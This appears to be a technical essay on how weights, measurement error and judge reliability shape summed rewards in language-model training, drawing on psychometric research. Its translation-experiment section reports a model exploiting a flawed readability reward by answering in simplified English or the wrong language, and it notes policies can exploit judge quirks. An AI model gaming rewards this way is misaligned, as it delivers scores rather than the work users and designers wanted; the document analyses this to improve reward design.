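Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly found that changing the reward weights affected when an auxiliary reward took over training, but not where training ended up. An auditor can use effective weights to predict the direction of the first update, but they are much less useful for predicting the final model.

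### What happened when rewards had unequal spreads

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, provide the closest published link between effective weights and training experiments. Their first theorem gives the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage for large groups:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Rᵢ is one term in the sum, including any weight. σᵢ is its standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with all the other terms. The numerator is therefore the term's covariance with the total, so the whole expression is the part–whole correlation. This is because, within a group, the advantage is the total minus one constant, divided by another, and neither step changes a correlation.

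Ichihara and colleagues also describe the result in words as the ratio σᵢ/σ, but this is true only if the rewards are uncorrelated. In the running example, harmlessness has a ratio of 0.18 and a correlation of 0.02 with the advantage. Their product is the effective weight, 0.004.

MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward within the group before summing the rewards with equal weights. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage.

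#### The bandit experiment

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the methods on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. There were 50 options and three rewards. Each reward equalled the option's average payoff plus random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict.

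Over five runs with groups of eight, GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner. The formula for effective weights helps explain why, since it gives the three rewards weights of about 1.03, −0.06 and 0.03 if the agent chooses at random.

All three rewards favour the same options on average, however, so the agent did not have to sacrifice one to improve another. Noise in the first reward masked the other two, which were more precise. The calculation above does not account for such noise, because it treats each score as a fixed property of the response. Random noise increases an aspect's effective weight but gives the policy nothing to learn. This is one reason *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) calculates separate effective weights for true differences and for measurement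 error.

#### The translation experiments

The translation experiments involve a real conflict between two rewards. Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models, each with about three billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was a formula for the readability of Japanese text. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with those by the original model.

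| Model | Training | Translation quality | Readability | Judge's preference over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
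| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered translation quality in all three models. In the most extreme case, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by sometimes returning a simplified English sentence instead, and one of these sentences scored 0.99 for readability.

Differences in spread probably contributed. In Llama's translations of the test texts, readability had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.23, depending on the type of text, and quality had one of 0.05 to 0.09. If the spreads were similar within prompts and the two scores were uncorrelated, readability would have an effective weight of 0.85 to 0.92, although the designers weighted the rewards equally.

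Two further comparisons support this explanation. Ichihara and colleagues tried rescaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated before training, and this also prevented the problem. They tested Dr. GRPO too, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It leaves the part–whole correlations unchanged, so it should not fix the imbalance. When Llama was asked to translate into Chinese, 15% of the original model's outputs were not in Chinese. The rate was 69% after GRPO, 71% after Dr. GRPO and 6% after MO-GRPO.

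The readability reward was also flawed, because it gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When the researchers added a large penalty for outputs that were not in Chinese, the rate of such outputs fell to about 1% under GRPO. With this penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to those of the original model 71.5% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. Most of the damage in this case therefore came from a loophole in one reward, and that reward's large spread pushed training strongly towards the loophole.

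The problem also varied between models. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without reducing translation quality. When aspects influence the sum unequally, a model may lose the weaker one, but whether it does also depends on what it can easily learn.

When rewards conflict, equalising their influence can keep a model from improving much on either. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a preference model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard that as the best outcome when both rewards matter, but a designer might reasonably doubt that such training is worthwhile.

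### Influence in published rankings

Compilers of international rankings had the same problem long before anyone trained language models on summed rewards. They add up indicators with published weights, and readers assume each weight shows how important its indicator is.

Paruolo and colleagues studied six such indices. They objected that effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as portions of variance. Instead, they asked how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one indicator were held constant. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared part–whole correlation. The squares need not add up to 1. In the running example they are about 0.57 for accuracy, 0.0006 for harmlessness and 0.60 for approval.

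Effective weights are worth keeping for rewards because they can be negative. If an aspect has a positive nominal weight but a negative effective weight, the designer can expect the first update to make that aspect worse. Squaring the correlation removes the sign, so the designer can no longer see this.

The gaps Paruolo and colleagues found were large on their measure too:

- In the 2009 Human Development Index, GDP per capita had three times the nominal weight of enrolment in education, but fixing either would have reduced the variance by a similar amount, about 84% and 81%. The four indicators correlated so strongly that each ranked countries in much the same order.
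- In a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.
- In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had the same weight of two sevenths. Fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance, and fixing the other less than a tenth. Some of the groups were negatively correlated, as harmlessness and approval are in the running example.

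#### Targets that no weights can reach

Compilers could try to correct this by adjusting the nominal weights until each indicator has its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the required weights for five of the six indices. In four of those five, some weights would have to be negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing well on those indicators.

For example, suppose helpfulness and approval correlate at 0.9, and the designer wants approval to have a quarter of the influence of helpfulness, measured by squared correlation with the composite. If approval has a weight of zero, the composite is just helpfulness, but approval still correlates with it at 0.9. Approval's influence is therefore 0.81, compared with 1 for helpfulness. Any positive weight on approval would raise its relative influence, so only a negative weight could reduce it to a quarter.

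This impossibility depends on the measure. Effective weights count an aspect's contribution through its own term in the sum, so an aspect with a nominal weight of zero has an effective weight of zero, however strongly it correlates with the others. In fact, designers can reach any set of positive effective weights with positive nominal weights, as long as no aspect is an exact linear combination of the others. Let t₁, …, t_K be the targets, which add up to 1, and choose the weights that minimise

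½ Var(R) − (t₁ ln w₁ + … + t_K ln w_K)

The logarithms keep every weight above zero and the variance keeps the weights from growing without limit, so a minimum exists. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so wᵢ Cov(rᵢ, R) = tᵢ. Adding these equations gives Var(R) = 1, which means each effective weight equals its target.

In the running example, nominal weights of about 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08 on the original scores produce effective weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But one point of harmlessness would then make up for 7.5 points of approval, compared with 1.5 before. The designer has to decide whether the original weights were meant as exchange rates between the aspects or as how much training should work on each one. If they were exchange rates, the designer should keep them and accept that training will do almost nothing for harmlessness while responses hardly differ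 in it. If they were meant to set how much training works on each aspect, they were wrong from the start.

Paruolo and colleagues recommend that compilers stop presenting nominal weights as measures of importance and tell readers how much influence each indicator actually has. Developers who publish their reward weights could do the same.

### When weights matter little

A good deal of psychometric evidence suggests that designers can worry less about weights. Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004), in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, tested several weightings on a mathematics exam for ninth-graders in Ontario, which had multiple-choice, short-answer and longer questions. For one version, taken by 1,256 students, they weighted the three types in the ratio 1:1:8. The weighted totals correlated at 0.974 with the plain sum of marks, and at 0.987 on a second version.

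The ratio was less extreme than it looks, because the longer questions already accounted for 96 of the 141 marks. The researchers only had to multiply the three scores by 0.62, 0.65 and 1.17. The abilities behind the three types of question also had correlations between 0.8 and 0.9, so a student who did well on one type usually did well on the others, whatever the weights.

Childs and colleagues quote Wang and Stanley's 1970 review, which reached the general conclusion that weights have the most effect in a composite with "a few relatively independent variables". When there are many positively correlated variables, such as individual test questions, even two sets of random weights produce almost perfectly correlated composites.

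A plain sum of three standardised aspects can differ greatly from a composite that multiplies them by 1, 1 and 8. The two composites correlate at 0.97 if every pair of aspects correlates at 0.85, but at 0.71 if the aspects are uncorrelated. With the correlations from the running example and the largest multiplier on approval, the composites correlate at 0.67.

Wang and Stanley's conclusion may well apply within a long rubric, where dozens of criteria tend to rise and fall together and the exact weight of each matters little. It is much less reassuring for a sum of accuracy, harmlessness and approval, because there are only three terms, they are weakly correlated, and two of them conflict directly.

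Nominal and effective weights can also agree when the components happen to have suitable spreads. In Brennan's worked example of a test, multiple-choice questions carry 60% of the available marks and written answers 40%, and their effective weights for true differences between candidates are 0.58 and 0.42. In the 2010 Human Development Index, three equally weighted components had nearly equal influence because their variances and covariances were similar. Designers can check whether their own nominal and effective weights agree by doing the same calculation on a sample of scored responses.

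The correlation between two composites is not a reliable way to check how much an aspect influences the sum. In the running example, dropping harmlessness produces a composite that correlates with the original at 0.98, because harmlessness had almost no influence on the original. Yet the dangerous response (9, 2, 9) and the decent one (7, 7, 6.5), which tied at 6.9, would now score 6.3 and 4.8.

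## Check how precisely the sum and the aspects are measured

The effective weights in the running example include measurement error. An auditor should find out how large that error is for each aspect as well as for the sum, because a precise sum can contain a very imprecise aspect.

### The reliability of a weighted sum

Mosier (1943), in *On the Reliability of a Weighted Composite*, showed how to calculate a composite's reliability from the weights, spreads, reliabilities and correlations of its parts. An aspect with variance σᵢ² and reliability ρᵢ has an error variance of σᵢ²(1 − ρᵢ). Multiplying this by the square of the aspect's weight gives its contribution to the composite's error variance, so:

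Reliability of R = 1 − [w₁²σ₁²(1 − ρ₁) + … + w_K²σ_K²(1 − ρ_K)] / Var(R)

In the running example, the error variances are 0.2 for accuracy, 0.125 for harmlessness and 0.9 for approval. Multiplying by the squared weights turns these into 0.05, 0.011 and 0.036. The composite's variance is 0.7135, so its reliability is:

1 − (0.05 + 0.011 + 0.036) / 0.7135 ≈ 0.86

The composite's reliability hardly depends on harmlessness, so it can be high even though half the variance in the harmlessness scores is noise. If the designer replaced the harmlessness judge with a random number generator whose output had the same spread, the harmlessness scores would no longer correlate with anything. The composite's variance would rise to 0.7525, but its reliability would still be 0.86.

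### One judge for several aspects

Mosier's formula assumes that errors on different aspects are independent, so that a judge who scores a response too high on accuracy is no more likely to score it too high on harmlessness. This assumption often fails when one judge scores every aspect, because a good general impression of the response may make the judge too generous on all of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

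*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for halo in 12 language models that scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. When a model gave all its sub-scores in a single call, the sub-scores reflected a common impression of the essay. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. It remains unclear whether models are more prone to halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they were at least as prone as trained human raters, but a check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible excess in the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs, to avoid halo.

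If one judge gave all three scores in the running example and its errors correlated at 0.5, the composite's error variance would almost double, from 0.097 to 0.184. The composite's reliability would be 0.74, but an auditor who assumed independent errors would still calculate 0.86. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009), a review for the English exams regulator Ofqual, cites a similar result, that a common version of the formula overestimates reliability when errors correlate positively.

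Shared errors can also hide a conflict between aspects. The observed correlation between harmlessness and approval scores is −0.3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, this implies a correlation of −0.45 between the true levels. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it implies −0.61, because the judge's general impression raises or lowers both scores together, which offsets part of the negative correlation between the true levels.

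An auditor can avoid assuming that errors in the aspect scores are independent by scoring each response on every aspect several times, computing a composite each time, and measuring how much a response's composites vary. This variation reflects any correlation between errors that change from one scoring to the next. It doesn't reveal a halo effect that the judge repeats every time, so the auditor also needs to vary the judge.

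### A reliable sum with an unreliable difference

Suppose accuracy and helpfulness each have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so each has an error variance of 0.2. Suppose also that they correlate at 0.7. If their errors are independent, the sum of the two scores and the difference between them both have an error variance of 0.4. But the total variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.4 for the sum and 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 for the difference.

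| | Total variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy plus helpfulness | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy minus helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

The sum of the two scores has a reliability of 0.88, higher than either score alone, but two thirds of the variance in the difference between them is noise. Most of what the two scores measure is common to both, and subtraction removes it while leaving the errors. A designer who wants to know whether a response gains helpfulness but loses accuracy needs the difference, so the reliability of the sum doesn't help.

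Averaging repeated scorings can fix the low reliability of the difference. If a score has reliability ρ, the average of k independent scorings has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which Mosier derives as a special case of the general formula. Raising the reliability of the difference from 0.33 to 0.8 would take eight independent scorings of each response.

When two aspects conflict, their sum is less reliable than their difference. If accuracy and helpfulness correlated at −0.7, the two reliabilities in the table would swap. The Ofqual review repeats a claim that a composite of two parts is never less reliable than the worse part, but the claim can fail when the parts correlate negatively, as it does in this example. If the designer standardised harmlessness and approval in the running example and added them with equal weights, the sum would have a reliability of 0.57 and the difference 0.77.

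### Where the noise comes from

The aspects that contribute most of the real variation in a composite need not contribute most of the error. In Brennan's example of a test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four written answers, the written answers contribute 42% of the variance in true scores, close to their nominal share, but 68% of the error variance. This is because four written answers give much less information about a candidate than 100 multiple-choice questions do. The composite's reliability is still 0.935, so the imbalance can't be seen from the total alone. Brennan modelled the figures on a real test, but they are not real data.

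Applying the same division to a reward is our own step. Independent errors add to an aspect's variance but not to its covariances with other aspects. We can therefore subtract each aspect's weighted error variance from its contribution to the composite and recalculate the shares.

| Aspect | Nominal weight | Share of observed variance | Share of true variance | Share of error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
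| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.434 | 0.514 |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.004 | −0.013 | 0.116 |
| User approval | 0.2 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.370 |

Removing the noise turns the effective weight of harmlessness from slightly positive to negative, because its own variance is then too small to outweigh its conflict with approval. Using the raw scores, we predicted that a first small update would raise average harmlessness by 0.001 points. With the noise removed, we predict that the same update would lower it by about 0.003 points. Both changes are trivial in size, but the designer intended harmlessness to rise.

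### Why reliability should not set the weights

A designer might respond by giving more weight to the aspects with the most reliable scores. Mosier worked out the weights that make a composite as reliable as possible, which are higher for aspects that correlate strongly with the others and lower for aspects with a large error variance. A reward weighted this way would emphasise overlapping aspects and give little weight to any that conflict with the rest, though these are often the ones that most need protection.

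Kane and Case (2004), in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*, studied how to weight pairs of tests, such as an essay and a multiple-choice paper. They assumed that the examiner had already decided how much each test should count, and they applied those weights to the true scores to define a target composite. Validity here means how well the observed composite estimates that target. They found that giving extra weight to the more reliable test makes the composite more reliable, but that validity rises only up to a point and then falls.

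In an invented example, accuracy has a reliability of 0.9 and harmlessness has a reliability of 0.5. The two are uncorrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The designer wants the plain sum of the two true levels.

| Weights on accuracy and harmlessness | Reliability | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 1.8 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

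Moving some weight away from the noisier score helps because it removes more error than information. Dropping harmlessness altogether gives the most reliable of the three rewards but the worst estimate of what the designer wanted. Similarly, in the running example, a reward based on approval alone would have a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the composite, but its correlation with the designer's target would be 0.76, compared with 0.93.

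*Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection and predictive validity* (Benton, 2018) quotes Kane and Case's warning that maximising reliability is generally "not a good strategy" when two scores are meant to measure distinct skills. Accuracy and harmlessness are also distinct, so if a harmlessness score is noisy, a designer would usually do better to measure harmlessness more precisely than to give it less weight in the sum.

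### What a reliability coefficient describes

Reliability is a share of variance, so it depends on both how precisely the judge scores the responses and how much the responses differ. An auditor should check whether imprecise scoring is the cause of low reliability before replacing the judge. In the running example, a typical error is 0.35 points for harmlessness, 0.45 for accuracy and 0.95 for approval. Harmlessness has the smallest errors but the lowest reliability, because the responses differ little in harmlessness. If their true harmlessness had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same judge would have a reliability of 0.97.

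The choice of responses can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is in training. Suppose the true average harmlessness of the answers has a variance of 1 between prompts. An auditor who pooled answers to many prompts would find a reliability of 0.9, although it is only 0.5 within a prompt. As with covariances, the within-prompt figure is what matters under GRPO.

Zhu (2026) demonstrated the problem with an experiment in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. The experiment used 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Zhu assembled 210 short answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, then decided which points each answer contained and produced usable verdicts for 180 of them.

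Zhu calculated a common reliability coefficient called KR-20, which is high when the points on a checklist tend to rank responses in the same order. With K points, pⱼ the share of responses that contain point j, and s² the variance of the total scores, it is:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

The coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.52. The model erred on 4.72% of verdicts, but treating the coefficient as a measure of the judge would have made it look mediocre.

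The near-exact match was partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470 on average, but the model's errors tended to occur in the same answers, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left after the exclusions, the data are also compatible with a difference of about 0.07 in either direction.

Zhu's simulation shows more firmly that the coefficient also depends on how varied the responses are. It held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses differed in the share of points they contained. The average coefficient rose from 0.01 for the most uniform set to 0.68 for the most varied. A judge that erred on 10% of verdicts could get almost the same coefficient (0.451) as one that erred on 20% (0.457) if the second judge scored a more varied set.

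Two other statistics were misleading in similar ways. With a pass mark of five points, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were right 92.8% of the time. The dependability index, a ratio based on squared distances from the pass mark, was only 0.600, and a perfect judge would have scored 0.543. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812, and a perfect judge would have scored 0.781, because this statistic treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error. Both statistics can be useful for studying a checklist, but neither estimates how often the judge is right.

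In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested judges by adding typing errors and line breaks to the instructions and by swapping in synonyms. They interpreted a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu objects that their coefficient also depends on how much the scored samples differ in quality. The objection is sound and applies to any fixed pass mark for reliability, including one for a reward.

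Zhu proposes that anyone who publishes results from a model judge should report four things:

- The composition of the test set: the number of checklist points, responses and questions, the standard deviation of the correct totals, and the average correlation between points.
- Every reliability coefficient alongside its value for the correct verdicts.
- The dependability index under its own name, without comparing it to an accuracy rate.
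- How often the judge accepts points that are absent and rejects points that are present, overall and for each line of the checklist, with confidence intervals that allow for several responses sharing a question.

Only the last of these describes the judge directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the designer knows which lines to rewrite. Real responses would probably be harder to judge than Zhu's, which repeated the same sentences word for word. If Zhu had counted the 30 results missing because of unusable outputs as wrong decisions, accuracy would have fallen from 92.8% to 79.5%.

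### Varying the judge, the instructions and the run

Reliability also depends on what counts as repeating the measurement. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a true score as the average over repetitions and lets the investigator decide what may change between them. Running the same model again with the same instructions reveals only the randomness in its output, so any preference specific to that model or wording becomes part of the "true" score.

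Generalizability theory deals with this by varying several conditions at once and estimating how much variance each one causes. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the method with simulated data. In the example, three models score 120 responses under four wordings of the same instructions, five times each, for a total of 7,200 scores. A statistical model then separates the true differences between responses from four sources of error that can change their order:

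- Wordings rank the responses differently (variance 0.052).
- Models rank them differently (0.154).
- Particular combinations of model and wording rank them differently (0.072).
- Scores vary from run to run (0.108).

The true differences have a variance of 1.089. If we average each response's scores over W wordings, M models and N runs of each combination, the error variance becomes:

0.052 / W + 0.154 / M + 0.072 / (W × M) + 0.108 / (W × M × N)

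The generalizability coefficient is the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances. An auditor can use it to compare designs before paying for them.

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

The usual check compares runs of one model with one wording, and agreement between those runs was 0.91 to 0.94. The coefficient for a single score was only 0.74. Using five runs barely improved it, but using four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

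*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real safety ratings. Three model judges rated 141 responses from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average rating. Disagreements between judges over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how they reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. Variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the original cost would cut it by only another 5%.

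Messing's percentages describe the error in an average over 141 responses, where randomness between runs largely cancels out. A training algorithm needs a score for each response, and Messing found that run-to-run noise is a large component of the error in those scores. The designer of a reward should therefore estimate the error components for single responses before deciding that extra runs are pointless.

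A judge's strictness matters less under GRPO, because taking two points off every response in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Such shifts don't affect the coefficient in the table either. Strictness does matter if the reward requires each aspect to reach a minimum, because a response could then pass or fail depending on which model judged it. Sunkavalli's judges differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

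#### Choosing the conditions

To apply this to a summed reward, an auditor would run the study separately for each aspect, with several responses to each prompt, and have the judge score one aspect per call. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which two experts check to make sure they all ask for the same thing. In Zhu's simulations of a study with 210 responses and only three wordings, a coefficient that averaged 0.865 ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of studies. Even if the judge is set to always give the same output for the same input, its scores can still depend on the wording.

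The auditor also has to decide whether the judges are a sample of possible judges or the only ones that matter. If only these three models matter, the coefficient for Kishore's largest design in the table is 0.98 instead of 0.93, because their shared quirks no longer count as error. For a reward, the lower figure is usually the right one, because the designer wants responses to be harmless, not just to be rated harmless by three particular models. A policy can also learn to exploit its judge's consistent quirks.

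Adding model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of r is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average.

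No generalizability study can detect a bias that every judge shares. Kishore made the simulated models favour long responses, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. This bias increased the apparent true variance, which made the scores look more reliable, and they still agreed well with human raters. Kishore found the bias by subtracting the human scores from the model scores and checking whether the difference grew with length. An auditor could do the same for harmlessness with a sample of responses scored by people, testing features that might mislead a judge, such as length, warnings and a polite tone.

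## Test whether separate scores add information to the sum

A designer has to score every aspect to compute the sum, but could then throw the separate scores away. Whether they are worth keeping depends on how much information about its aspect each score adds to the sum.

Examiners face the same choice when they decide whether to print section marks, which they call subscores, beside a candidate's total. The total on a mathematics exam can be a better guide to a candidate's algebra than the algebra mark is. The algebra mark comes from only a few questions, so it is noisier than the total, and people who are good at algebra tend to do well in the rest of the exam too.

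### Haberman's criterion

Haberman's *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005; journal version 2008) proposes a criterion for deciding whether subscores add information to the total score. The criterion compares two predictions of a candidate's true subscore, which is the average the candidate would get over many repetitions of that section of the test.

Without any scores, the best guess for every candidate is the average subscore, and the mean squared error of that guess is the variance of the true subscores. An examiner can improve on it by using either the candidate's subscore s or the candidate's total x:

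Prediction from the subscore = mean(s) + ρ × (s − mean(s))

Prediction from the total = mean(s) + c × (x − mean(x))

Here ρ is the subscore's reliability. It pulls an unusual score towards the average, because some of the score's distance from the average is probably error. The constant c is the covariance between the true subscore and the total, divided by the variance of the total.

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of the original error that a prediction removes. It equals the squared correlation between the predictor and the true subscore. For the subscore, that is simply its reliability. For the total it is:

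PRMSE of the total = Cov(true subscore, x)² / (Var(true subscore) × Var(x))

A subscore has added value if its reliability is higher than the total's PRMSE.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) uses a test for trainee teachers as an example. An imaginary candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 in total, near the average of 78.6. Her true mathematics score is estimated at 13.1 from her mathematics score and 18.3 from her total. The first estimate is more trustworthy because the mathematics score has a reliability of 0.85, while the total has a proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 0.76. In the other three sections, the total predicts the true section score better than the section score itself does. For science, the figures are 0.72 for the subscore and 0.79 for the total, so the total is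 a better guide to how much science a candidate knows.

### The criterion in the running example

Applying the criterion to a reward is derived here, but the algebra is the same. To find the covariance between an aspect's true level and the composite, we take the aspect's covariance with the composite and subtract its weight times its error variance. The subtraction is necessary because an error in the aspect's score raises or lowers the composite without any change in the true level. For accuracy:

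Cov(true accuracy, R) = 0.635 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.535

True accuracy has a variance of 0.8 and the composite has a variance of 0.7135, so the composite's PRMSE is 0.535² / (0.8 × 0.7135) ≈ 0.50.

| Aspect | PRMSE of its own score | PRMSE of the composite | Added value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Harmlessness | 0.50 | 0.008 | Yes |
| User approval | 0.90 | 0.55 | Yes |

All three scores pass the test, and the composite is almost useless for estimating harmlessness. Suppose a response scores 6 on harmlessness, one point below the average of 7, and its composite is one point above average. The estimate of its true harmlessness is 6.5 from the harmlessness score and 6.96 from the composite, which is almost the same as guessing the average.

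The covariance between true harmlessness and the composite is 0.010 − 0.3 × 0.125 = −0.0275, a correlation of about −0.09. This agrees with the earlier finding that the small positive effective weight of harmlessness comes from measurement error.

An unreliable score can pass this test. Harmlessness passes because the composite predicts it so poorly. If its reliability were only 0.2, meaning that four fifths of its variance was noise, and the observed variances and correlations stayed the same, it would still pass, by 0.20 to 0.07. An auditor should therefore check an aspect's reliability as well as its added value.

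The criterion can also reject fairly reliable scores. The accuracy and helpfulness scores discussed earlier each have a reliability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.7. Their sum predicts true accuracy with a PRMSE of 1.5² / (0.8 × 3.4) ≈ 0.83, which is higher than the accuracy score's own 0.8. The same is true for helpfulness, so neither score has added value.

#### Borrowing from the other scores

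Sinharay and colleagues recommend that examiners consider combining a subscore with the total, or using all the subscores together. On the teachers' test, either method raised the PRMSE for science to 0.83. In the running example, adding the composite to the harmlessness score only raises its PRMSE from 0.50 to 0.51, but using all three aspect scores raises it to 0.57. The approval score helps because popular responses tend to be less safe.

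An auditor could use this combined estimate to monitor harmlessness, but it would make a poor reward. It falls by about 0.03 points for each extra point of approval, so it would penalise a perfectly safe response for earning more approval.

### A shortcut

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer an approximation that examiners can use while they are still planning a test:

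Value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 r₁ − 0.67 r₂

The ratio estimates the subscore's PRMSE divided by the total's, so a subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1. Here r₁ is the subscore's reliability, and r₂ is the disattenuated correlation between the subscore and the rest of the test, which estimates how strongly their true levels correlate. We compute r₂ by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

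One of their examples is a section of an exam for doctors in training. The section has a reliability of 0.59, the rest of the exam has a reliability of 0.93, and the two correlate at 0.61. r₂ is therefore 0.61 / √(0.59 × 0.93) ≈ 0.82, and the ratio is 1.15 + 0.51 × 0.59 − 0.67 × 0.82 ≈ 0.9. Because this is below 1, the section mark is not worth reporting. Haberman's exact method gives 0.59 / 0.68, which also rounds to 0.9.

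The two methods led to the same decision for all 12 subscores that Feinberg and Wainer compared, but the ratios can differ. For another section of the same exam, the equation gives 1.3 and the exact method gives 2.0. For harmlessness in the running example, the equation gives about 1.6, but the true ratio is about 60. Feinberg and Wainer derived the equation from simulated licensing exams, so a reward designer should use it only for a quick yes or no on whether a score adds information.

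### How often real subscores pass

Most subscores in educational tests fail this criterion. Sinharay and Haberman (2008), in *Reporting Subscores*, applied it to a variety of tests in use and found added value in "only a handful". In a larger survey of 25 tests, Sinharay (2010) found 16 in which no subscore passed. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and only some of their subscores passed. Sinharay's simulations suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correcting for measurement error.

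A modest observed correlation is not enough to show that two scores are distinct. Sinharay and colleagues describe a test for fifth-graders with 55 questions on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The two scores correlate at only 0.65, but their reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.59, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.92. The total score predicts each true subscore better than the observed subscore does.

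Acting on a subscore from a short section can do harm. Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' test into three short versions, each with ten questions on mathematics and ten on science. On one version, 6,035 candidates scored in about the lowest quarter for science, so a college might have given them extra lessons. But 34% of them scored above the lowest quarter on another version, and 49% did on the third. A developer who retrains a model because of a low score on a ten-line checklist takes a similar risk.

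These failure rates probably don't carry over to a reward made of accuracy, harmlessness and approval. Many of the exams were designed to measure one broad ability and only divided into sections afterwards, whereas a reward designer scores several aspects because they differ. The exam results are a better guide to the individual criteria within a long rubric, because these criteria often overlap and each may be scored with a single yes-or-no verdict.

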